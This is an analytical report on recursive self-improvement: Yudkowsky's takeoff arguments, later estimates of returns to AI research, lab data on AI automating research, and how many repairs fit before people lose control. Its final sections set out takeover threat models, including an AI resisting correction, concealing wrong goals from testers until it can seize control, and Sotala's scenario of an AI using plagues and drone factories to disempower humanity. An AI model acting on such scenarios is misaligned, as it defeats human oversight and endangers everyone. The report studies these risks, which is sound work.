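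Hanson's reply defends his modelling method but not the estimate it produced. Yudkowsky offers no alternative estimate, and concedes that his own model makes only "vague qualitative predictions". The Lucas critique is a good reason to expect the old curve to stop holding, but calculating the new one still takes a model, as it did for an economist who foresaw the shift in the 1970s. Yudkowsky is probably right that better minds would raise growth above Hanson's estimate, but whether people could still respond depends on how far above. Hanson was still unpersuaded in his 2014 post on foom.

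### What larger brains are evidence of

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies in the brain's algorithms. He therefore rejects a scaling law in which four times the hardware produces that difference. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size were all that separated modern humans from *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor, the change should have taken much less time than it did.

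Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from brain size by considering how the body divides its energy among the brain, the immune system and other uses. If an extra unit of energy did more for reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would shift energy there until the returns were equal. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, perhaps because the animal can already outwit its prey, the brain should shrink. Similarly, people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting after they buy efficient bulbs.

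Yudkowsky infers from the growth of human ancestors' brains that better algorithms made each additional unit of brain more valuable, which favored larger brains. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

A small model (again not Yudkowsky's) gives the condition for this to happen. Let B be the size of the brain, c the cost of a unit of brain, and a the efficiency of its algorithms, so that the amount of thinking is aB. Let the value of one more unit of thinking fall as (aB)^(−ε), where a larger ε means that returns diminish faster. The brain stops growing when the benefit of another unit equals its cost:

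a(aB)^(−ε) = c

Solving for B gives

B = a^((1−ε)/ε) · c^(−1/ε)

Better algorithms enlarge the brain only if ε is below 1. If ε is 1.5, an eightfold improvement in the algorithms halves the brain. If ε is 0.5, a fourfold improvement makes the brain four times larger, but if ε is 0.8, the same growth takes a 256-fold improvement. So the growth of brains is evidence against steeply diminishing returns but compatible with moderately diminishing ones. The brain also grows if c falls, for example because a richer diet makes energy easier to get, even if the algorithms stay the same. In his announcement, Yudkowsky said only that better wiring was "presumably" the cause.

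He acknowledges that this settles little. The return on brain size depends on larger brains improving thinking and on better thinking producing more surviving children, and neither link is reliable. John von Neumann, his standard example of genius, had one child. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the returns on size may have levelled off recently. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at about 0.3, but childhood nutrition might explain part of that.

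Yudkowsky argues that intelligence rose a long way without an exponential increase in hardware, so an AI might make large gains on existing computers, without new factories. He admits that he knows relatively little about returns on size. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, thought that computing power had turned out to matter far more than Yudkowsky's models implied.

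### Gains that may not repeat

The gap between chimpanzees and humans may come partly from numbers and language instead of better brains, and a species acquires language only once. Yudkowsky considers several rounds of replies to this objection. One reply is that people may pass on only a small fraction of what they know, so AIs able to copy whole skills would gain as much again. A response to that is that going from passing on nothing to passing on 1% may have been worth more than going from 1% to 99% would be.

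A related objection is that human thought is already fully general, so no higher level remains. Yudkowsky considers this objection weaker, because some people will never understand linear algebra, even though with unlimited paper and patience they could simulate by hand a mind that does.

Yudkowsky grants that humans crossed some thresholds that nobody can cross again. But he doubts that such a young species, which still cannot rewrite its own code or expand onto new hardware, has crossed all of them. He also says that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim like this. He therefore has a reason not to assume that gains stop at the human level, but no evidence of how large the next gain would be.

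### Speed, numbers and the efficiency of civilization

Some discoveries have to wait for others. Nobody could have invented the transistor before people understood electricity, and Intel doesn't double its research staff to get new chips in half the time. A neuron fires a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most a hundred sequential steps. A 2013 processor could run about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. Yudkowsky infers that a fast mind might make a long chain of discoveries in little calendar time.

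The main objection is that a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments. Astronomers already use every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would help them little. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers, rather than instruments, are the limit in most fields. This is weaker evidence than he needs, because the people who operate the instruments go home too. If they are the limit, an AI needs to do physical work faster as well as think faster. He accepts that an AI might spend some time waiting for better tools, but he expects the wait to look short from outside.

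Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about speed relied heavily on fast hardware, but by 2013 he thought that better algorithms would matter more and that hardware speed would probably not be a key continuing factor. He still expected very fast thinking to arrive at some stage, but left open whether that would happen before or after an AI could act faster than governments, which need weeks or months to respond.

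Yudkowsky's example for returns on population is Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the world, played over the Internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the team. The team played far above the level of its best members, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and he added a note that this substantially weakens the evidence.

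Yudkowsky sees the same poor scaling in science, where far more researchers worked between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970 but, in his judgment, produced no more change. He mostly blames scientific institutions, which an AI would not share, though he says the sociology of science isn't his field. One commenter on the announcement preferred the explanation that the easy discoveries are made first, which would apply to an AI as well. Another proposed measuring the effect with rated chess teams of two, three and four players. Yudkowsky guessed that teams of up to about five scale fairly well and that the losses appear with hundreds or thousands of people.

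Yudkowsky uses these losses to estimate what an AI has to beat. Multiplying seven billion people by the activity of their synapses gives about 10^26 operations a second. He then lowers this figure because most people aren't scientists, scientists sleep and attend to other things, and each has to learn from scratch what others already know. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match what remains.

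He attaches no numbers to the deductions, and they have to be very large. If one person in ten thousand works on the relevant problems for a quarter of the time, that leaves 2.5 × 10^21 operations a second, roughly 70,000 times what the fastest supercomputer of 2013 could do. Waste inside brains and duplication between them would have to account for the rest. That is possible, since people are very bad at multiplying long numbers, but they are much better at recognizing faces, and nobody knows which of these tasks is more like doing science.

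### The evolutionary record

Yudkowsky puts the most trust in evidence from the pace of human evolution. On the rough dates he uses, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. If improving a brain got much harder as the brain got better, the second step should have taken longer. He adds that rivals should then have caught up with the leader, as they have among poisonous animals, where no species is far ahead.

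Yudkowsky uses standard results from population genetics to answer the objection that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, perhaps a thousand times stronger, so that a great deal of selection produced only a modest gain. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of size N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3% and 100,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. If the advantage were a thousand times smaller, the chance would be 0.006% and the time 768,000 generations. That is about 19 million years, much longer than humans and chimpanzees have been separate, so the improvements that did spread must have given a substantial fitness advantage.

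This is his strongest argument, but the formulas set a lower limit on gains in fitness, not in ability. He concedes that the two can differ. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverer than the rest, a tiny mental advantage greatly increases fitness. An AI working on protein folding gets no such benefit.

Yudkowsky extends the argument from evolution to AI by imagining that the mind's own intelligence replaces natural selection as the source of improvement. If intelligence has risen as some power of the total effort spent on it, that power is the exponent a in the earlier equation dy/dt = m·y^a, with y as the total effort. Growth diverges only if a is above 1, and a chart of skull sizes isn't precise enough to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1. Yudkowsky also assumes that each step should be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection. He points to the freely rotating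 wheel, which engineers use everywhere and evolution has hardly ever produced.

The evolutionary record may also reflect luck, since nobody is there to notice on planets where intelligence failed to evolve. Drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky compares the problem to lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, whether it normally takes ten hours or a hundred. Very improbable steps in evolution should therefore look evenly spaced across the Earth's history. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short for such a step, so he thinks this part of the record is roughly as reliable as it seems.

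Earlier steps could still be very difficult. Yudkowsky suggests that if many self-improving AIs all stalled at the same point below the level of a mouse, that point might be one such step, and the first AI to get past it might then advance easily. He has little confidence in this suggestion, but if it is right, a long series of harmless failures would be poor evidence about the first success.

### One project or many

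Even if knowledge produces more knowledge, the leading country doesn't pull steadily away from the others, because knowledge crosses borders. Yudkowsky notes that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Like Hanson, he explains humans' lead over chimpanzees by the fact that human knowledge didn't spread to chimpanzees.

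Very high returns could still make one project dominant despite leaks. Yudkowsky's deliberately absurd example is a trick that gives its finder superintelligence five seconds later, before any rival is likely to find it. A seven-day lead could matter in the same way if growth rises steeply near the end. Locality thus depends largely on the size of the returns, so any doubt about the returns is also a doubt about locality.

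Two points moved Yudkowsky "significantly" towards accepting that many AIs might advance together, though he still expected one to win. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared ideas, and Hanson had argued that AI designs would converge. Yudkowsky also thought the outcome might depend on policy, if a well-funded and careful project could get far enough ahead.

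However, a careful project would be at a disadvantage to less careful competitors, whose AIs could start modifying themselves earlier. The careful project's AI might have to prove that each change to its code preserved its goals, and so would need to be better at computer science before it could safely start.

### Curves that history could refute

Since no single law fits chess programs, brains, computer chips and scientific papers, Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down the curves it believes relate investments, such as researcher-hours or computing power, to results. Each side would also say which past observations would rule out which curves, and how the curves constrain one another. Somebody would then build a common model so readers could see which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and hardest stage would be to weight the surviving curves by simplicity and fit with history,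 and calculate a probability for each outcome.

Yudkowsky completes none of these stages, even for his own position. His equations include the sequence for the fizzle, the results from population genetics and the 2008 equation for researchers who run on their own chips, which he again declines to treat as a forecast. He gives no equation for the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He thinks the full project would take at least a doctoral thesis, and he expects it to answer a few yes-or-no questions but not to predict any dates.

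He thought one of those answers would be that there will be an explosion. He admitted that he would probably expect to find a problem in a trustworthy-looking model that gave the opposite answer, though he would try to hold it to no higher standard than a model he agreed with. This candid admission shows how much of his confidence came from informal arguments made before the project began.

The paper is less definite about timing than the 2008 posts, in which Yudkowsky expected the rise to take weeks or hours. It allows that an AI might spend anywhere from seconds to years improving itself before it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky is also less sure how capable an AI must be to start the process. In 2008 he thought it would need to do AI theory, but his median guess in 2013 is somewhere between an improved version of existing search programs and a fast artificial von Neumann. He suggests that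 even a fairly unintelligent program might start the process by making very many small improvements.

### What the paper leaves out about correction

The paper deals with the argument's second, third and fourth premises, which concern returns, speed and locality. It supports the first premise by considering how capable an AI must be before it can improve itself. It does not formalize the loss of second attempts. Yudkowsky deliberately excludes the possibility that people might monitor an AI or slow it down, because he wants to know how fast it could improve if it tried before asking whether anyone could stop it. This is a sensible way to study growth, but it leaves out the human response on which a second attempt depends.

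He comes closest to the subject in a short summary of his wider views. If an AI can grow quickly by human standards, he writes, plans that rely on reacting to it, restraining it or punishing it are unlikely to work in the long run. He repeats the premise that a badly aimed AI would resist correction, and now extends the reasoning of the murder pill to most goals an AI might have. He adds that the uranium in Fermi's pile does not push a control rod back out, while an AI will look for ways around obstacles unless its goals forbid it. He states these claims briefly, refers readers to other work, and connects none of them to a growth curve.

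Yudkowsky gives no direct argument for the last premise, that people learn too little from weaker systems, but his account of Fermi's pile is relevant to it. Fermi's first critical reaction was safe because he understood neutrons well enough to know what would happen when the rod came out. If Fermi had simply piled on uranium to see what it did, Yudkowsky writes, he would have endangered students at the University of Chicago. A first attempt can therefore succeed if people have learned enough from theory or earlier experiments, but Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood minds nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium.

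Near the end, Yudkowsky writes that "we probably only get one chance" to build something smarter than ourselves that cares about what we care about. He says this while discussing powers that nobody has foreseen, and he presents it as something he already believed, without deriving it from the returns on reinvestment. Answers to two questions he leaves open would help test the claim. The first is how steep the growth curve is near the human level, which determines whether the world has time to react once a powerful AI is plainly visible. The second is whether early growth is smooth or jerky. If it is smooth, people have less reason to fear that a slowly improving system will suddenly take off.

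## What later models and laboratory data say about those returns

Economists and AI researchers later wrote down some of the growth curves that Yudkowsky had asked for in 2013. To make the problem manageable, they set intelligence aside and compared how much research goes into AI software with how much the software improves.

In later models, r usually stands for the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort, meaning all the work ever done on it, doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when a better AI adds as much research as twice the copies would. Doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

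While people do the research, a laboratory can keep progress going at any positive r by hiring more researchers. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the supply of researchers depends on the software. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two copies. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, two copies need three months for the second, and four copies need four and a half months for the third. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress slows. In this example r is about 0.63.

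Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two copies finish the second in a month and a half, and four copies finish the third in about five weeks. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the infinite series adds up to eight months. Here r is about 1.7. Improvements get harder to find in both examples, but in this one the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

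This connects r to the earlier equation dy/dt = m·y^a. Let y be the quality of the software and W the cumulative research, so that y = W^r. If AI does the research, W grows at a rate proportional to y, and therefore

dy/dt = m·y^(2 − 1/r)

The exponent is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. An r of 2 gives an exponent of 1.5, and the curve diverges at a finite date. An r of 0.5 gives an exponent of 0, and software improves in a straight line.

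### Estimates from the history of software

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, took most of their data from Epoch AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch compared this with the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, and its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle.

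Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures. Developers also improve AIs after training, such as with better prompts and tools, and they add abilities that efficiency measures miss. Each might double r, so their best guess was about 1 to 4. But computing power grew throughout the period, and researchers may have needed that growth to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes, though they hesitated to give a number.

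Only the first set of figures comes from measurement. The adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine the answer. The author count is also a rough proxy for research effort. If many newcomers contributed little, effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher than Epoch's estimate.

An r above 1 cannot last forever, because software on a fixed set of computers can improve only up to some limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how far software could improve before reaching that limit. They interviewed people about possible gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain and put the guesses into a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Replying to a critic, one of them conceded that the uncertainty about the limits was far wider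 than the simulation allowed, and that a fair range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

The limits affect the size of an explosion much more than its length. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 3.3 months and make the software about a thousand times better. The next 23 doublings take about three days and make it another eight million times better.

### Computing power as a ceiling

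AI research needs ideas and experiments, and experiments need computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well thinking and computing power can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce computers. If σ is below 1, scarce computers limit research effort however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

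The estimates use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the laboratories' changing mix of the two should make it possible to estimate σ, which measures how easily one substitutes for the other. A simple version of the model gave 2.58, which means they substitute easily. A second version counted the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, which become more expensive as the models grow, and gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

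The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The second version also controls for training computing, which removes most of the variation it is meant to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

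Labour and computing are complements whenever σ is below 1, but that range allows anything from a negligible speedup to a very large one. In the simple version of their model, labour and computing can be given equal weight and equal starting levels. If computing then stays fixed, unlimited labour can at most double research effort when σ is 0.5. The ceiling is 16 times the starting level when σ is 0.8, and 512 times when σ is 0.9.

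Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of computers. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small trials. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

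Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise a difficulty for this reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Much past progress consisted of methods that work better at large scale, so its benefits depended on laboratories building ever larger models. In the extreme case, if an AI's ability equals its training computing multiplied by either its algorithmic efficiency or its training computing, whichever is smaller, then with computing fixed, better algorithms eventually stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues also give the counterargument that researchers may have developed methods for large models because they expected to have large models. With computing fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

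### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more generally against the claim that self-improving AI would gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed people. He attributes this claim to Good, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. He argues that predicting such unusual growth requires correspondingly strong evidence, and that the existing arguments do not provide it.

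One of his objections is that research has become less productive. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. He adds that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, that physics limits what hardware can do, and that performance usually rises more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, for example, steady gains have required exponential increases in computing power.

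Research on chips became much harder, but it would still have passed the test for accelerating progress if the chips had been able to do the research. Over roughly the same four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar values, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though they think both may be too high. But chips could not do the research, and each generation also needed new factories, so Thorstad's point about slow steps still holds. Whitfill and Wu tried to quantify the same objection.

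His point about performance depends partly on the choice of scale. A chess rating is roughly a logarithm of the odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a feedback loop is the same on any scale of AI ability, because a change of scale cancels out. The important question is whether a better AI shortens the time to the next improvement.

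Thorstad's strongest argument is about the burden of proof. An estimate of r that ranges from 0.5 to 2 is too uncertain to support a confident prediction of an explosion or a confident denial of one, and he argues only against the prediction.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Eth and Davidson examine what would happen after AI takes over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine researchers who are mostly economists, ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people are still part of it. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI raises the growth rate of AI ability even when staff and computing power stay constant. In their model this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

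return to research × research gained from better AI × ability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. The paper estimates it by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets it at 1. The last quantity comes from Epoch's capabilities index, on which making training e (about 2.7) times more efficient adds 6.5 points. The remaining quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make researchers at least about 15% more productive.

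The best evidence on that quantity is a survey in which engineers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, said the model made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% a point.

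The result is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The table changes only that rate in the calibration, using estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
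| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the fourfold gain that the engineers reported would already meet the threshold, but the lower survey figures still would not. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year now that AI does some of it, and that would raise the threshold again.

The calibration is "very loose", according to a research note by two of the paper's authors, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The productivity gain per point also seems to be rising. As the paper notes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

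Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long explosion. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, so it might advance quickly in mathematics and programming but much more slowly at work that is hard to check.

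### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence about AI doing AI research comes from AI developers, and outsiders have verified little of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives a timeline of how the company's own work changed. Until 2023, its staff wrote code and documents much as people did at other technology companies. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit entire files.

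According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by then, up from less than 5% before the first release of its programming agent. Each engineer produced about eight times as much code as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since an agent may write longer programs than a person would, and research also requires good choices about what to try. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested those choices, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

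An index Anthropic published in September 2026 found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. Both findings can be true if people still do most of the work that limits the pace.

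OpenAI, too, uses programming agents heavily. In July 2026 it announced that the share of its research computing devoted to running them had grown a hundredfold in six months. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced on his blog. He guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that OpenAI values the agents, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries the company gets for the money.

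METR measured results more directly, using a public contest to shorten the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR put the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each further 1%, a figure it called very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimized version. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the models found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

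Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that does R&D to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples in an orchard. This suggests that adding more copies of the same AI soon stops helping. The comparison doesn't settle how much harder a problem the next model can solve, and the feedback loop depends on that as well as on the number of copies.

### Partial automation and the last human tasks

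*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) uses "autonomous recursive self-improvement" only for systems that produce, test and install successive improvements with little human direction. The distinction matters for these figures because even extensive AI help with research is not evidence that such a process is under way.

The difference matters for speed because the remaining human work can hold back everything else. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a formula for this limit. If AI can do a fraction α of research tasks and people must do the rest, research capacity can never exceed

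L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the capacity of the human researchers alone and σ, which must be below 1, now measures how easily one research task can replace another. The table gives the limit as a multiple of L, on the assumption that the AI has unlimited computing power.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if tasks cannot replace each other (σ near 0) | Limit if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
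| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Anthropic's 26% measures the share of work that Claude leads, not the share of tasks it could do alone. But if the two are close, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the formula predicts the absence of a twofold acceleration. The limit on acceleration rises slowly as the first half of tasks is automated and very steeply near the end.

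### The speeds that the evidence permits

The second premise of the 2008 argument requires returns to stay high over a long range of ability. Past research only partly supports this. In several fields, software improved fast enough to give an r above 1, but computing power was also growing at the time, and people did the research. Nobody has measured r for AIs more able than people, which is the range of ability that matters most to the premise.

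The range from 0.5 to 2 leaves the third premise, about speed, almost entirely unsettled. The next table shows how long software would take to double ten times, becoming about a thousand times better, after AI takes over all the research. Eth and Davidson suggest that the first doubling might then take about a month. They estimate that efficiency was already doubling about every six months in 2025, so the last column assumes that automation brings no initial speedup.

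| r | First doubling takes 1 month | First doubling takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 years | over 500 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 4.8 months | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 1.7 years |

Training could lengthen the fast cases if each new AI needs its own training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months, but no explosion can finish much sooner. If each run takes 25% less time, the total falls to eight months. Eth and Davidson mention ways to improve an AI without retraining it, so training time is an obstacle rather than a firm limit.

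On these estimates, a takeoff could take months or decades. Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the whole takeoff lasts weeks or hours, needs a higher r or a much faster start than Eth and Davidson assume. Individual doublings could still become that fast. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, the tenth takes about 32 hours.

Several companies have so far handed over research piece by piece to systems they also sell, while people choose the goals and check much of the work. This differs from the path he described, in which the takeoff begins once a single project's AI can do AI theory. The gradual handover has given the companies years to measure AI's contribution.

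Gradual automation could still end in a sudden rise in research capacity, because automating the last human tasks has the largest effect. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. If a laboratory went from automating 90% of its research tasks to 99% in six months, with σ at 0.5 and enough computing power, the limit on its research capacity would rise a hundredfold.

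## Which premises the no-retries conclusion needs

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to last weeks or hours, but later estimates of the returns on self-improvement allow anything from months to decades, so it matters how much his conclusion depends on a short takeoff. We can test this by removing the premises of his argument one at a time and asking whether the goals an AI has at the threshold would still be permanent. This test is original to this report, though later writers have examined several of its steps.

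### How many repairs fit

Suppose an AI fails in a way that reveals its wrong goals, and people will lose control after d more doublings of AI ability. If each doubling takes a time T and one repair takes a time H, the number of repairs that fit is about

dT / H

A repair means finding the fault, changing the AI and testing the new version. Suppose each repair takes three months (H) and the AI's capability doubles six times (d) between the first visible failure and the point when people lose control, making it 64 times as capable. If capability doubles once a year, people have six years, which is enough time for 24 repairs. If it doubles every four months, they have time for eight. If it doubles every week, they have six weeks and can't finish even one.

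A slower rise gives people more chances to repair an AI before it becomes too strong to correct, though they still can't repair it afterward. They also learn something from each early repair about the stronger systems to come.

The formula treats H as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can probably also speed up alignment research greatly. If so, H would shrink along with T. The table starts with a three-month repair and ability that doubles once a year. In the middle column, two of the three months are research, which speeds up at the same rate as AI progress, and the third is testing and decision-making, which always take a month.

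| Ability doubles every | Repairs if none of the work speeds up | Repairs if two-thirds speeds up | Repairs if all of it speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 4 months | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| 1 week | 0 | 1 | 24 |

If all the work speeds up, people can make 24 repairs at any speed, though at the fastest they would have to finish one every 42 hours. If each repair includes a month of work that can't be sped up, they can make only one at that speed. So the premise about speed still matters even if AI does most of the alignment research, as long as part of each repair takes human time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about institutions, which would have to handle new problems much faster than they were designed to, with no time for "slow trial and error".

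The formula also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. Suppose instead that the first takes four months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. Six doublings then take about 13 months, enough for four repairs of three months each. If people notice the fault only after three doublings, they have less than four months left, enough for one repair.

These counts are upper limits, because people may not use the chances they get. Christiano expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that ordinary commercial failures therefore won't force anyone to solve it. A company that received eight warnings could respond with eight patches that each stopped the behaviour customers had complained about but left the AI's goals unchanged.

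### Concealment as a substitute for speed

If an AI hides its wrong goals until it can take control, d is zero, and there is no time for a repair whether the AI's ability doubles every week or every ten years. The commenter on "Hard Takeoff" who expected people to fail even if the rise took six months was relying on this. The argument can therefore use concealment as a premise instead of speed.

This replacement is demanding, however, because the AI must have the wrong goals, understand that people would correct them, and fool its makers at every level of ability below the threshold. According to a summary of *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, a paper on how the case for AI risk changed over time, people would presumably see weaker AIs try to hide their goals and fail, unless a sudden jump in ability prevented it. Suppose a slow rise in ability passes through six versions of an AI, and testers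 have an independent 30% chance of catching each one. They would catch at least one version 88% of the time, but only 30% of the time if a jump skipped five of the versions.

The chances are probably not independent, because a trick that fools the testers once may fool them again. Catching an AI also helps only if its makers then remove the cause. Training it until it passes the test may leave the goal in place and teach the AI to hide it better.

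Christiano doubts that AIs would conceal how capable they are. He argues that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive work, which should weed out any that hold back. People would then see slightly less capable systems before they met the dangerous one. This answers the worry about hidden ability well, but an AI could show everything it can do and hide only what it wants. Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, AIs with many different motives would all perform well in training, because good performance preserves their influence. Developers could therefore measure an AI's ability accurately and still see no failure that would prompt a first repair.

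### An advantage without self-improvement

Even if no AI ever improves itself, people might still build one that is too strong to correct. They might run an existing design on much more hardware, make a discovery of their own, or train many ordinary models, each a little better than the last. The no-retries conclusion needs an AI with what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to disempower all of humanity if it tries. Whether people can take that power back doesn't depend on how the AI got it.

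Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a hard takeoff would be sufficient to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage but is not necessary. The AI only needs to be good enough at one kind of attack to overcome people's defences, and able to keep itself running afterward. In his example, an AI that is exceptionally good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics decimates society with plagues, then builds its own infrastructure using drone factories that it bought legally.

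How capable an AI needs to be also depends on its goals. Sotala compares an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi with one that wants to make living people happy. The first could destroy civilization to remove a threat, while the second would have to take control without killing many people, which is harder. Any AI that relies on power stations run by people has a reason to leave those people alone until it can replace them. But an AI that expects people to destroy it may attack before it is sure it could rebuild.

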